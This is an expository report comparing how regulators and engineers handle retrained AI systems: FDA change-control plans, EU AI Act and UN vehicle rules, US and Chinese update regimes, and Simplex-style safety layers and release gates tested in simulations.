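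The study could rule out a large loss of sensitivity with only 83 IPF patients because it tested both versions on the same patients. The versions agreed on 290 of the 300 people in the study, and chance in who was included affected both equally. If the researchers had tested version 2 on a separate group of the same size and compared the result with version 1's old score, the uncertainty in the sensitivity difference would have been about 15 points either way instead of about five.

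The same 300 patients had also provided the main test of version 1. None of them were in the training data, but reusing a test set carries risks, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new independent validation. Testing both versions on new patients would have provided fresh evidence with the precision of a paired comparison. It would also have been expensive, since doctors had used surgical tissue to confirm the diagnosis in 95 percent of the original cases.

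IMVARIA was closely involved in the study. The researchers who wrote the paper say they developed Fibresolve, and they list the company among their affiliations. The full design of the network is proprietary, and other researchers have to ask for the outputs on individual patients. This is within the rules, because a PCCP leaves the testing to the maker, but it means the published evidence for version 2 comes from people with an interest in the result.

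### How many makers use plans

In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found plans in only 28 of them (17 percent). Carvalho and colleagues count only 15 AI devices with a plan up to the end of 2024, which can't be right if 28 devices gained one in that year alone. The higher figure is probably closer, because Almarie's team checked each device's summary by hand.

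Radiology accounts for most AI devices, but only 15 of 125 radiology devices (12 percent) had a plan, compared with 13 of 43 devices (30 percent) in all other specialties combined. American makers included a plan about twice as often as foreign ones.

Timing explains some of this, because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until 4 December 2024, after makers had submitted nearly all of that year's devices. Almarie and colleagues also suspect that makers were unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations. Many makers may also retrain too rarely for a plan to be worthwhile. AI devices on the 510(k) route took a median of 151 days to clear in 2024, so a plan would save roughly five months for each change it covers. A company that expects to update its model once in three years might prefer to apply again.

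Both counts stop at the end of 2024, so they can't show whether the final guidance led more makers to use plans. Neither count includes the updates released under those plans. All 168 devices were in the FDA's middle risk class, so the 2024 figures are not evidence of how the agency would treat a plan for a device in the highest class.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that a maker planned in advance, but it gives much less detail about what a plan should contain. High-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change that affects compliance or the intended purpose is a substantial modification only if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment.

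*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4) and Recital 128. Article 43(4) also has an exemption for systems that keep learning in use. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The maker of a locked model doesn't need this exemption, because a planned change already falls outside the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23).

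Deciding when a change "affects" compliance is difficult. CERRE gives the example of software that ranks job applicants. The employer retrains it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In a variant, the employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, which may alter the risks without any change to the code or the training data. The text of the Act does not settle either case, nor would it settle the case of an eye-disease classifier that becomes more accurate overall but slightly less accurate for older patients.

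Carvalho and colleagues criticise the Act for this vagueness and contrast it with the FDA's approach. The vagueness also gives providers an incentive to define their first assessment broadly because, as CERRE points out, they can choose its breadth and a broader definition means fewer assessments later. The FDA guards against this by asking for a limited number of specific changes, but the Act has no comparable text for a European assessor to cite if they think a plan is too broad. Even a properly planned update can cause problems in other systems, such as hospital software that uses the updated system's output.

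CERRE wants the European Commission to publish criteria for when a change affects compliance, with lists of changes that do and do not. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series that included its paper. These companies would all benefit from predictable rules, as would regulators, who otherwise have to argue each case without published criteria.

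The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to write such guidelines but sets no deadline for the ones on substantial modification. The amended article sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that draft guidelines from May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk. In June, CERRE described the guidelines on substantial modification as still in development.

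Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026, so there is some time left. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to do this for medical devices. Makers designing products for 2028 therefore know when the rules start but not exactly which ones they will face.

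Medical devices also have their own EU law, the Medical Device Regulation. A significant change to a device can trigger a new assessment under this law too, usually by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to leave their models unchanged once on the market.

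In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the regulation. A maker would submit a plan with its application, much as in the United States. The proposal was still going through the European Parliament and Council in late August 2026, and Freyer and colleagues say it might not be adopted.

### Changes nobody foresaw

Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but think it solves only part of the problem. A plan covers changes that the maker can anticipate when applying, and they argue that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate what they will need to change. They add that plans in the United States have been only as flexible as the regulator allows. One of the five authors works for Philips, which makes medical devices, but the objection can be judged on its merits.

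The more a maker has to foresee, the more serious this objection is. The skin-lesion plan in the FDA's examples covers any smartphone with a good enough camera, including models that do not exist yet. The maker only has to foresee the kind of change and know how to test it. Similarly, a plan for a driving system could allow engineers to add new types of road user to the training data, provided the network then passed set tests on the new type and all the old ones. The maker would not have to predict specific types, such as three-wheeled delivery vehicles. The objection is much stronger when a device gains a new function, or when a new hazard requires a test that nobody has designed.

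It makes sense to send changes like these back to the regulator, because advance approval is only as safe as the tests meant to keep bad versions from reaching the public, and a reviewer can't evaluate a test that does not exist. Similarly, the FDA considers most changes to a device's approved conditions or patients difficult to assess in advance. If the monitor's maker could start selling predictions of future instability under a plan for reducing false alarms, hospitals would be relying on an ability that no one outside the company had examined.

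Because of this limit, a plan can speed up most releases but do little to shorten the most dangerous delays, which are those for urgent fixes. In the hypothetical case of a fortnightly release and a 26-week assessment, suppose a plan covers twelve of every thirteen releases, which then need no separate assessment. If the thirteenth release fixes a hazard that nobody expected, drivers still wait 26 weeks for it, just as they would if the component were frozen. The manufacturer can keep shipping routine updates in the meantime only if it leaves the fix out of them.

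Makers can reduce the problem by amending their plans as they learn. The FDA accepts a special 510(k), a simpler form of application, for some amendments if there are well-established methods for evaluating them. Regulators could also approve broader categories of change from the start. But the broader the category, the less a reviewer knows about what the maker will eventually release. Approval then becomes more a judgment of the maker's process, because safety depends more on how well the maker chooses its data, runs its tests and deals with failures.

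## Approving the manufacturer's update process

Under the third proposal, the authority examines the manufacturer instead of each new version. Auditors check how the company's engineers choose training data, test a new version, keep track of which cars have it and respond to incidents. The company then releases updates itself, while the authority watches how the cars perform.

Supporters argue that new versions come out too fast for anyone to approve each one. A company's test procedures change much more slowly than its networks, so an auditor's findings can stay relevant for years. The company's engineers also know what they changed and see the fleet data first.

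### How Regulation 156 works

Carmakers in countries that apply UN Regulation 156 already work under a version of this idea. The regulation covers vehicles that can receive software updates and came into force on 22 January 2021 (UN, 2021).

The manufacturer first has to describe its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. It signs a declaration that it has the necessary procedures and demonstrates them to an approval authority. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check the manufacturer at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. A manufacturer that releases a version every two weeks would ship about 78 versions under one three-year certificate.

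The authority also approves each vehicle type for updates and tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the company has done what its documents describe. For example, the car must have enough power to finish an update before it starts one.

The regulation identifies software by a number called an RXSWIN, in which the X stands for the number of another UN regulation. An R171SWIN, for instance, identifies the software relevant to a car's approval under Regulation 171, the driver-assistance rules that RDW applied to Tesla. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register that links each number to exact software versions, along with data for detecting whether someone has altered them.

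The R171SWIN has to change only when new software leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars can therefore have the same number but differently trained networks, if the manufacturer decided that the difference did not affect the approval. An inspector would need other information to tell them apart.

Suppose the manufacturer has retrained its perception network to recognise three-wheeled delivery vehicles. It has to work out which approved systems the update affects and whether it changes any of the parameters used to approve them. It must also consider three more specific questions:

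1. Do any entries in the approval documents need to change?
2. Do the old test results no longer cover the modified car?
3. Does any change to the car's functions affect its approval?

The first and third questions may be easy to answer. The approval documents are unlikely to list the network's millions of parameters, and recognising one more kind of vehicle is arguably not a new function. The second question is much harder, because retraining could have changed how the car responds in any of the old tests. Regulation 156 sets no numerical limit on how far the network's behaviour may shift before those tests are no longer valid.

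If the manufacturer decides that the approval still holds, it can release the update without asking anyone. It must record the update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, whether the manufacturer sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority. The authority can accept that the car still complies or ask for another test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. Regulation 156 sets out this procedure for its own approvals, and other UN regulations use much the same one.

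The manufacturer therefore decides whether anyone outside the company examines a new version before release. An auditor may later find a bad decision in the records, but by then the software may have been on the road for months.

A UN working document on AI in vehicles is stricter about retraining. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, retraining creates a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment, as well as a controlled release under Regulation 156. The manufacturer could then not treat a retrained network as the same software, though it could still do much of the checking itself.

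Regulators have been tightening the system for identifying software. A later series of amendments to Regulation 156 makes the identification number mandatory for updates to registered vehicles, GlobalAutoRegs reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan, still under discussion in September 2026, to add provisions on software numbers and updates to 13 UN regulations, including those on brakes and steering. But another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, would remove a duty to declare software versions with every change, on the grounds that manufacturers already declare them under the other regulations.

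Countries are also reluctant to rely on each other's audits. Several delegations have opposed automatic recognition of foreign management-system certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also reports that industry groups objected in September 2026 to a proposal to require the same authority to issue both the certificate and the vehicle approval. They warned that two or three authorities could end up approving the same management system. The industry has a point about duplicated work, but regulators have reason to be cautious, because a foreign authority's judgement that a company is well run is harder to check than a braking distance.

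### The 2026 rules on automated driving

Regulation 156 is mostly about managing updates. The UN's rules on whether an automated driving system is safe enough are newer. Its vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They cover systems that do all the driving while switched on, unlike Tesla's supervised system.

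The forum adopted two matching texts because countries approve cars in different ways. Regulation 185 is for countries that use UN type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in this agreement are expected to start bringing some or all of a global regulation into national law. A country that decides it can't do so has to tell the forum why.

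Both texts require an automated driving system to pose no unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. At a meeting in March 2026, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the meeting record.

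The safety management system must cover the whole life of the driving system, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that it must be audited. The safety case must show that the driving system can do all the driving within its operating domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world tests as sources of evidence. Assessors can then run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let them choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. A manufacturer that doesn't know the scenarios in advance can't tune its software to them.

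According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft requires the manufacturer to submit three kinds of report once the cars are on the road: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Each car must also record safety-relevant data.

When the software changes, the manufacturer has to make sure its safety case is still true. Consumer Reports welcomed the demand for both a management system and a safety case because a document written once would go out of date as updates arrive. After retraining the perception network, for example, engineers would have to revisit every claim that relied on tests of the old one, and either repeat the tests or argue that the old results still apply. The manufacturer would also have to follow Regulation 156 and ask for an extension if the change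 affected the approval.

Late in the drafting, negotiators were still working out how to handle updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the titles of UK proposals on software updates from July, September and October 2025. On 6 November the UK asked the group to delete a paragraph on validating software updates, saying it should have been removed when the group approved the October provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). The UK submitted a revised request on 28 November, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

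The UK presented the deletion as tidying up, which is plausible because Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to confirm that each update has passed validation, so a second paragraph could have been redundant. The deletion would be more serious if the paragraph had given authorities a right to see the validation before release, because Regulation 156 lets manufacturers keep the evidence in their own records.

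The forum has left further work on updates to a new group. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agreed work items for the second phase include "system updates and thresholds" and driving systems that consist of a single AI model. The work on updates will presumably cover how large a change must be before an authority has to reassess the system. The group is due to meet for the first time in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its proposed terms of reference give it until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. A manufacturer that updates its system every two weeks would release more than 50 versions between those dates.

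A Dutch proposal from October 2026 would rely even more on auditing. Manufacturers would have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs lists avoiding "re-approval of model updates" among the proposal's intended benefits. That would be compatible with RDW's checks on significant Tesla updates only if the audit replaced re-approval only for minor updates.

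The EU keeps more direct testing alongside the audits. Its special approval scheme for driverless vehicles limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year, which also limits how many cars a bad version can reach. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift the limit for automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves at up to 30 km/h. In return, it added specific tests for which the authority sets the pass marks. For instance, assessors place an object in the car's path in the middle of a parking space, behind a curve and on ramps. Fixed tests like these suit a car park better than a city, where no list of scenarios could be close to complete.

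### Self-certification in the United States

American law gives the manufacturer more freedom before release. It certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority has to approve the design first. NHTSA can investigate possible defects once the cars are on the road. No federal standard sets a minimum level of driving skill for an automated system, so a manufacturer can normally change how its cars drive without asking NHTSA.

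The law becomes stricter once somebody finds a safety defect. The manufacturer has to report it to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists, notify owners and fix the cars for free. The fix can be an over-the-air update, but the company still has to treat it as a recall. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation, and the company can challenge that order in court.

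This arrangement lets a manufacturer release a fix without waiting for approval. But unlike Regulation 156, it doesn't require anyone to audit update procedures before the manufacturer starts releasing software. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases would become "unreviewed self-attestations" if NHTSA adopted them without an independent check. It suggests that the agency could assess them itself or require outside experts to.

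For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation in July 2026 on topics including safety management systems, safety cases and improvements after deployment. Comments are due by July 2027, so American manufacturers may operate for some time without binding rules on these topics.

### China's limits on updates

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on connected vehicles that requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before releasing them. If an update changes a car's approved technical parameters, the manufacturer must first have the approval changed. The notice also bars companies from using updates to hide defects or avoid responsibility for them.

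In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the ministry called in manufacturers to discuss driver assistance. According to press reports, the ministry told them to test updates properly before release and to send them out less often. From January 2026, new vehicle types had to meet a national standard on software updates similar in approach to Regulation 156. That month, China's delegate told the UN working party that her country was preparing national rules based on the draft global regulation, with more detailed requirements.

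Under a filing requirement, the authorities learn about an update before drivers receive it, which neither American law nor Regulation 156 guarantees. The requirement also discourages companies from using customers as testers. But pressure to release fewer updates can delay urgent fixes as well as unfinished features, unless regulators exempt the fixes. Less frequent releases can also be harder to test, because each one combines more changes.

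### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA tried to approve companies rather than products in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. In 2017 it chose nine participants, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. It planned to appraise each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive culture. Companies that did well would be able to release lower-risk medical software with a shorter review or none at all, and the FDA would monitor how the software performed in use.

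The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons. Its powers center on judging devices, and it concluded that it would need new legislation to run such a scheme. It could not make participants provide information that existing law did not already require. To stay within the law, it tried the approach on new types of device reviewed through the De Novo route, which left it with few products to study.

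The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether the idea works. It showed that an agency can't easily replace product review with company review under laws written for products, but not whether companies that score well in an appraisal release safer software, which is what the FDA most needed to know. Three months later, Congress changed the law to allow change plans for individual devices rather than company review.

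### When a good process ships a bad version

A careful company can still release a version that is worse than the last, because its engineers may test thousands of situations and miss the one in which retraining caused a regression. An auditor who confirms that they followed every procedure learns something about the company, but still doesn't know whether this particular network will stop for a child on a scooter.

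Supporters reply that monitoring will reveal the problem and a recall or another update will fix it. How well this works depends on how common the failure is and how much the cars drive. Suppose a fleet normally has one reportable incident per million kilometres, and a new version doubles that rate. After 10 million kilometres, the manufacturer would expect 20 incidents instead of 10. A statistical test with a false alarm rate below 5 percent would then have about an 84 percent chance of detecting the change.

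The 40,000 cars using Tesla's system in the Netherlands each drove an average of about 60 kilometres a week with it switched on. At that rate, they would take four weeks to cover 10 million kilometres, and a manufacturer on a fortnightly schedule would have shipped two more versions by then. A million cars driven the same way would take only 28 hours. But in either fleet, the bad version would cause about ten extra incidents before the test was likely to detect it.

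After that, a quick response matters more for the large fleet. The million cars would have eight or nine extra incidents for every further day spent investigating and withdrawing the version, or 60 in a week. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by sending the update to 1 percent of its cars first. But those 10,000 cars would need almost 17 weeks to cover 10 million kilometres, so the proposal would lose most of the speed that made it attractive.

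Statistical tests are even less useful for detecting a rise in deaths. At five deaths per billion kilometres, the same test would need 2 billion kilometres of driving to detect a doubling, which would take even a million cars about 33 weeks. Measures based on near misses could give an earlier warning, provided they predict crashes.

Manufacturers may not need to wait for statistics if engineers can see from one well-recorded crash that, for example, the car mistook a trailer for an empty road. Finding such a cause is harder when a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned the UN group in October 2026 that failures in such systems are difficult to reproduce and their root causes difficult to find. Engineers who can't explain a crash can't be sure that retraining has fixed the problem.

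Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to state how far their systems have driven, because a crash count means little without the distance. Regulators would need the distance for each version to compare them. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its incident-reporting requirements for three more years in a form that it said would reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information. That could make serious incidents easier to spot, but the reports would not help anyone calculate crash rates unless they included distances.

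The new UN rules have weaknesses here as well. A UK list of problems from October 2026 includes the logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", the category of events manufacturers must report most urgently. That month, the European Commission proposed objective criteria for classifying events and an explicit link from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. Without that link, an authority could receive a worrying report and have no set procedure for reconsidering the approval.

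The Commission also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Regulation 156 doesn't meet this need, because it requires a car to be able to restore its previous software or enter a safe state only when an update fails or is interrupted, and a dangerous network can install without error. A manufacturer may be able to switch off the driving feature remotely until it has a fix. This is quick and probably the best response to a serious regression, but it disrupts a driverless taxi service and is worse for passengers who can't drive.

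Monitoring and recall therefore work well for failures that are frequent, easy to recognise and quick to reverse, but poorly for rare, severe ones, because people have to be hurt before anyone knows that the new version is worse. A company audit does little to reduce that harm unless the auditors also require strong tests before release, or some protection in the car that still works when the new network is wrong.

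## Retraining behind a fixed safety layer

A safety layer can protect passengers when testing fails to catch a bad network. Engineers put the most important safety constraints into the layer and keep it small, so they can test it far more thoroughly than a network, or even prove that it meets its specification. Because they rarely change the layer, the evidence from these tests and proofs stays valid for years.

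In the hypothetical case of fortnightly releases and a 26-week assessment, the assessors would spend the 26 weeks on the safety layer. Once they approved it, a fix to the component behind it could reach drivers within two weeks. This works only for hazards that the layer can prevent.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

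Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. They run the fast program but allow it only to rearrange items, not to add, delete or alter them. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, so engineers could replace that program every day without proving anything new.

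Sorting is a convenient example because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it, but it is often impossible to check whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's easier check is whether a simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If it could, the command goes through.

A Simplex system has a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, and a baseline controller that engineers have verified. A decision module, also verified, switches between them. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact rule for the switch. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the system takes action *a* in state *s*. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the baseline controller is acting. The decision module switches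 to the baseline controller whenever the network proposes an action for which *f*(*s*, *a*) lies outside *R*. The system is then still inside *R*, so the baseline controller can keep it safe.

The baseline can keep a system running when stopping isn't an option, as with an aircraft in flight. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers, neither of them learned. The normal controller is sophisticated, and the secondary one is based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

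Sha also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. If both share a computer, a retrained network that needs more processing time could make the simple part run late, even if nobody changes the simple part's code.

### A stopping-distance rule

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its safety layer needs 0.5 seconds to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, which then slow the car by 6 m/s². The car covers 10 metres during the delay. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), or 400/12 = 33.3 metres. The car therefore needs 43.3 metres to stop, and the layer brakes when a stationary obstacle is nearer than that.

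The manufacturer can retrain the planner, the component that chooses the car's path and speed, without changing this rule. If a new planner commands acceleration towards a parked lorry, the layer still brakes at 43.3 metres.

Retraining the perception network is different if the layer takes its distances from that network. Suppose a retrained version estimates that the lorry is 50 metres away when it is really 40. The car is already too close to stop in time, but the layer does nothing because 50 is more than 43.3. If the network keeps overestimating by 10 metres, the layer brakes when the lorry is 33.3 metres away, and the car hits it at about 39 km/h.

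The layer is unchanged and any proof about its code is still correct, but the proof assumed accurate distances, and retraining made them inaccurate. Anything the layer relies on must be as stable as the layer itself. This car's layer could measure distance with its own radar and speed with sensors on the wheels. If the radar is accurate to within 2 metres, engineers can add 2 metres to the threshold so that the car brakes at 45.3 metres.

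They could instead keep using the perception network and add a margin for its errors, such as 10 metres. But the next version might have larger errors, so they would have to recheck the margin after every retraining. The safety layer would then depend on fast re-verification of changed networks, which it was meant to make unnecessary.

A safety layer with its own radar can detect a large object ahead, but if it must also stop for red lights, it usually needs another learned component to recognise them. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a similar limit in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*: a safety layer can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

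A fixed safety layer is an even worse fit for the eye-disease classifier. The layer could reject blurred photographs, but no simple rule can confirm that a retina is healthy, because checking the diagnosis is about as hard as making it. The only obvious baseline is to send every patient to a specialist, which would defeat the purpose of the device.

### Shielding

Engineers can work out the rule for one car and one obstacle by hand, but the calculation becomes difficult when constraints interact. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to generate the safety layer, called a shield, automatically. Engineers supply a simplified model of the environment and write the constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time. An algorithm builds the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment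 may make any move the model allows. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when a valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Designers don't have to specify this limit, because it follows from the constraints.

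A shield can give the learned component a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the component's chosen action if that action is unsafe. Replacing actions suits frequent retraining better because it works even with a finished component whose designers never planned for a shield. Engineers can instead build the constraints into the learned component, but *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes that they then have to construct the component again whenever the objectives or conditions change.

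However, a component that trains behind a shield can come to depend on it. In one variant, the learner receives the normal reward even when the shield has replaced its action, so training does not discourage unsafe proposals. Phan and colleagues found this kind of dependence when they trained networks to control a simulated inverted pendulum. In one setup, a safe action replaced each unsafe one during training, and the network learned only from the replacement. The trained network then proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When they penalised the unsafe proposals instead, the network made none in 1,000 runs.

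Assessors may have approved a car's braking layer as a rarely used backup. If the manufacturer then retrains the car's planner, the new version could trigger the layer at every junction. The manufacturer should therefore track how often each version triggers the layer, even if no car crashes.

### Retraining while the baseline drives

In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stayed off after a failure until a person turned it back on. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, that controller is a neural network, which is retrained while the baseline controller is in charge. The network continues to propose actions, and a simulator predicts where each would lead. Training penalises unrecoverable actions and rewards good ones. The decision module returns control to the network once the system is far enough from the edge of the recoverable region, or once a simulation predicts that the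 network won't need overriding again soon.

Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the baseline took control 456 times, which allowed about 71,000 small updates to the network. They then ran the old and new networks without the safety layer from the same 1,000 starting points.

| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
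|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that would have triggered the layer | 100 | 79 | 8 |
| Runs that timed out without triggering the layer or reaching the target | 35 | 49 | 22 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |

The final network was better on every measure, but after 20,000 updates more runs had timed out than before and the average reward had fallen slightly. A manufacturer that stopped retraining at that point would have shipped a network that needed the safety layer less often but did worse on those two measures.

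They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. The baseline can only turn the pump off, so the layer has to step in before a dangerous dose. The initial network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained one in none. The researchers had deliberately under-trained the initial network, so a manufacturer should expect a smaller improvement.

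These results also assume that both controllers know the full state of the system. A car whose network estimates a 40-metre distance as 50 metres does not meet that assumption, and more retraining of the planner would not help.

The later design in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) can retrain the network without a simulator by using the baseline controller's actions. Phan and colleagues had decided against using those actions because the network might learn to imitate a controller built for safety rather than performance.

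### Repeated upgrades in simulated robots

A layer that prevents collisions does not stop a new version from being worse at its job, so manufacturers still need to check versions before release. Two simulation studies from one research group measured what such checks catch and what their drawbacks are.

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a two-armed robot to put a peg in a hole. They did four runs of 13 rounds each. In three rounds of each run, they replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its parameters. A release gate then tested the new and current versions 30 times each and accepted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10 percent lower than the current one's.

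The gate rejected all 12 damaged versions, which was almost certain to happen because even the least damaged one had lost 16 percent. It also rejected 22.5 percent of the versions that the researchers had not damaged. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary retraining can also make a robot worse, but nobody established which versions were sound. The rate was zero in two of the runs and 40 and 50 percent in the other two, so 22.5 percent is a poor guide to what another manufacturer would see. Each wrongly rejected version would further delay the fixes it contained.

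In separate runs without the gate, the researchers released every version and relied on a detector that restored the previous version if performance fell more than 15 percent below the median of the last three rounds. The detector caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses came from the same run, where the measured drops of 6.0, 9.5 and 13.4 percent were below the 15 percent threshold.

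In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a longer series of checks on a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They compared each new version's interface, permissions, behaviour and recovery procedures with what the robot's existing software expected. Versions that passed went through isolated tests and then ran in shadow mode, receiving the same inputs as the active version without controlling the arm. After activation, the software monitored each version and could restore the previous one.

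| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Upgrades after checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success in the final round | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations in the final round | 0% | 60% | 0% |

An unsafe activation is a new version that leads to unsafe behaviour once it is in control. In a set of five runs with immediate upgrades, the rate of unsafe activations reached 100 percent in round four. The table shows the final round of a larger set of 15 runs. With checks, the rate stayed at zero in every round.

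We can infer little about ordinary updates from these rates because the researchers had planted faults in 24 of the 42 candidate versions. The rates do show that the checks can stop the kinds of faults they were designed to stop.

Task success was about 5.5 points lower with the checks, although a gap of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.094). Compared with never upgrading, immediate upgrades raised task success by 7.4 points and checked upgrades by only 1.9. If those averages are right, the checks removed about three-quarters of the benefit of upgrading. Even so large a loss may be acceptable for a robot that works near people.

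Qin and colleagues also describe a hypothetical fault that a safety layer would miss. A new version of the grasping skill grips 40 percent harder and skips an alignment check that the robot's recovery procedure relies on. Each grip stays below the force limit, so a layer that examines one action at a time allows them all. The problem shows only when someone compares the new version's behaviour with the old one's.

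### Layers that are too cautious

The robots in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* also had a safety layer, which the researchers tested by deliberately sending unsafe commands. On five tasks with one arm, the layer cut violations by 98 to 100 percent, mostly by stopping the robot. There was a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and the layer cancelled the robot's whole movement on at least 97.9 percent of steps in those tasks.

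No robot finished a task with the layer on. This is weaker evidence against the layer than it seems, because four of the six tasks used untrained networks, and with the layer off, robots succeeded at only one task, in one trial out of 50. The share of cancelled movements is better evidence that the layer was at fault. The original evaluation counted violations but not completed tasks, so a robot that never moved would have received a perfect score.

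The layer had sensing faults too. In the original software, it checked a default position that the arm never occupied. On the two-armed task, it monitored only one arm, and violations fell by just 34.9 percent. Retraining the robot's skills would not have corrected any of these errors, because retraining does not change the layer.

The stopping-distance rule would be too cautious in ordinary traffic. Drivers often learn to keep a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. The layer would brake whenever its car followed another at that distance, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Engineers could allow for the movement of the car in front. If that car can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so the following car needs a gap of only 18.3 metres. But the layer would then have to measure the other car's speed and assume a limit on how hard it can brake. A less cautious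 layer is usually more complicated, which makes it harder to verify.

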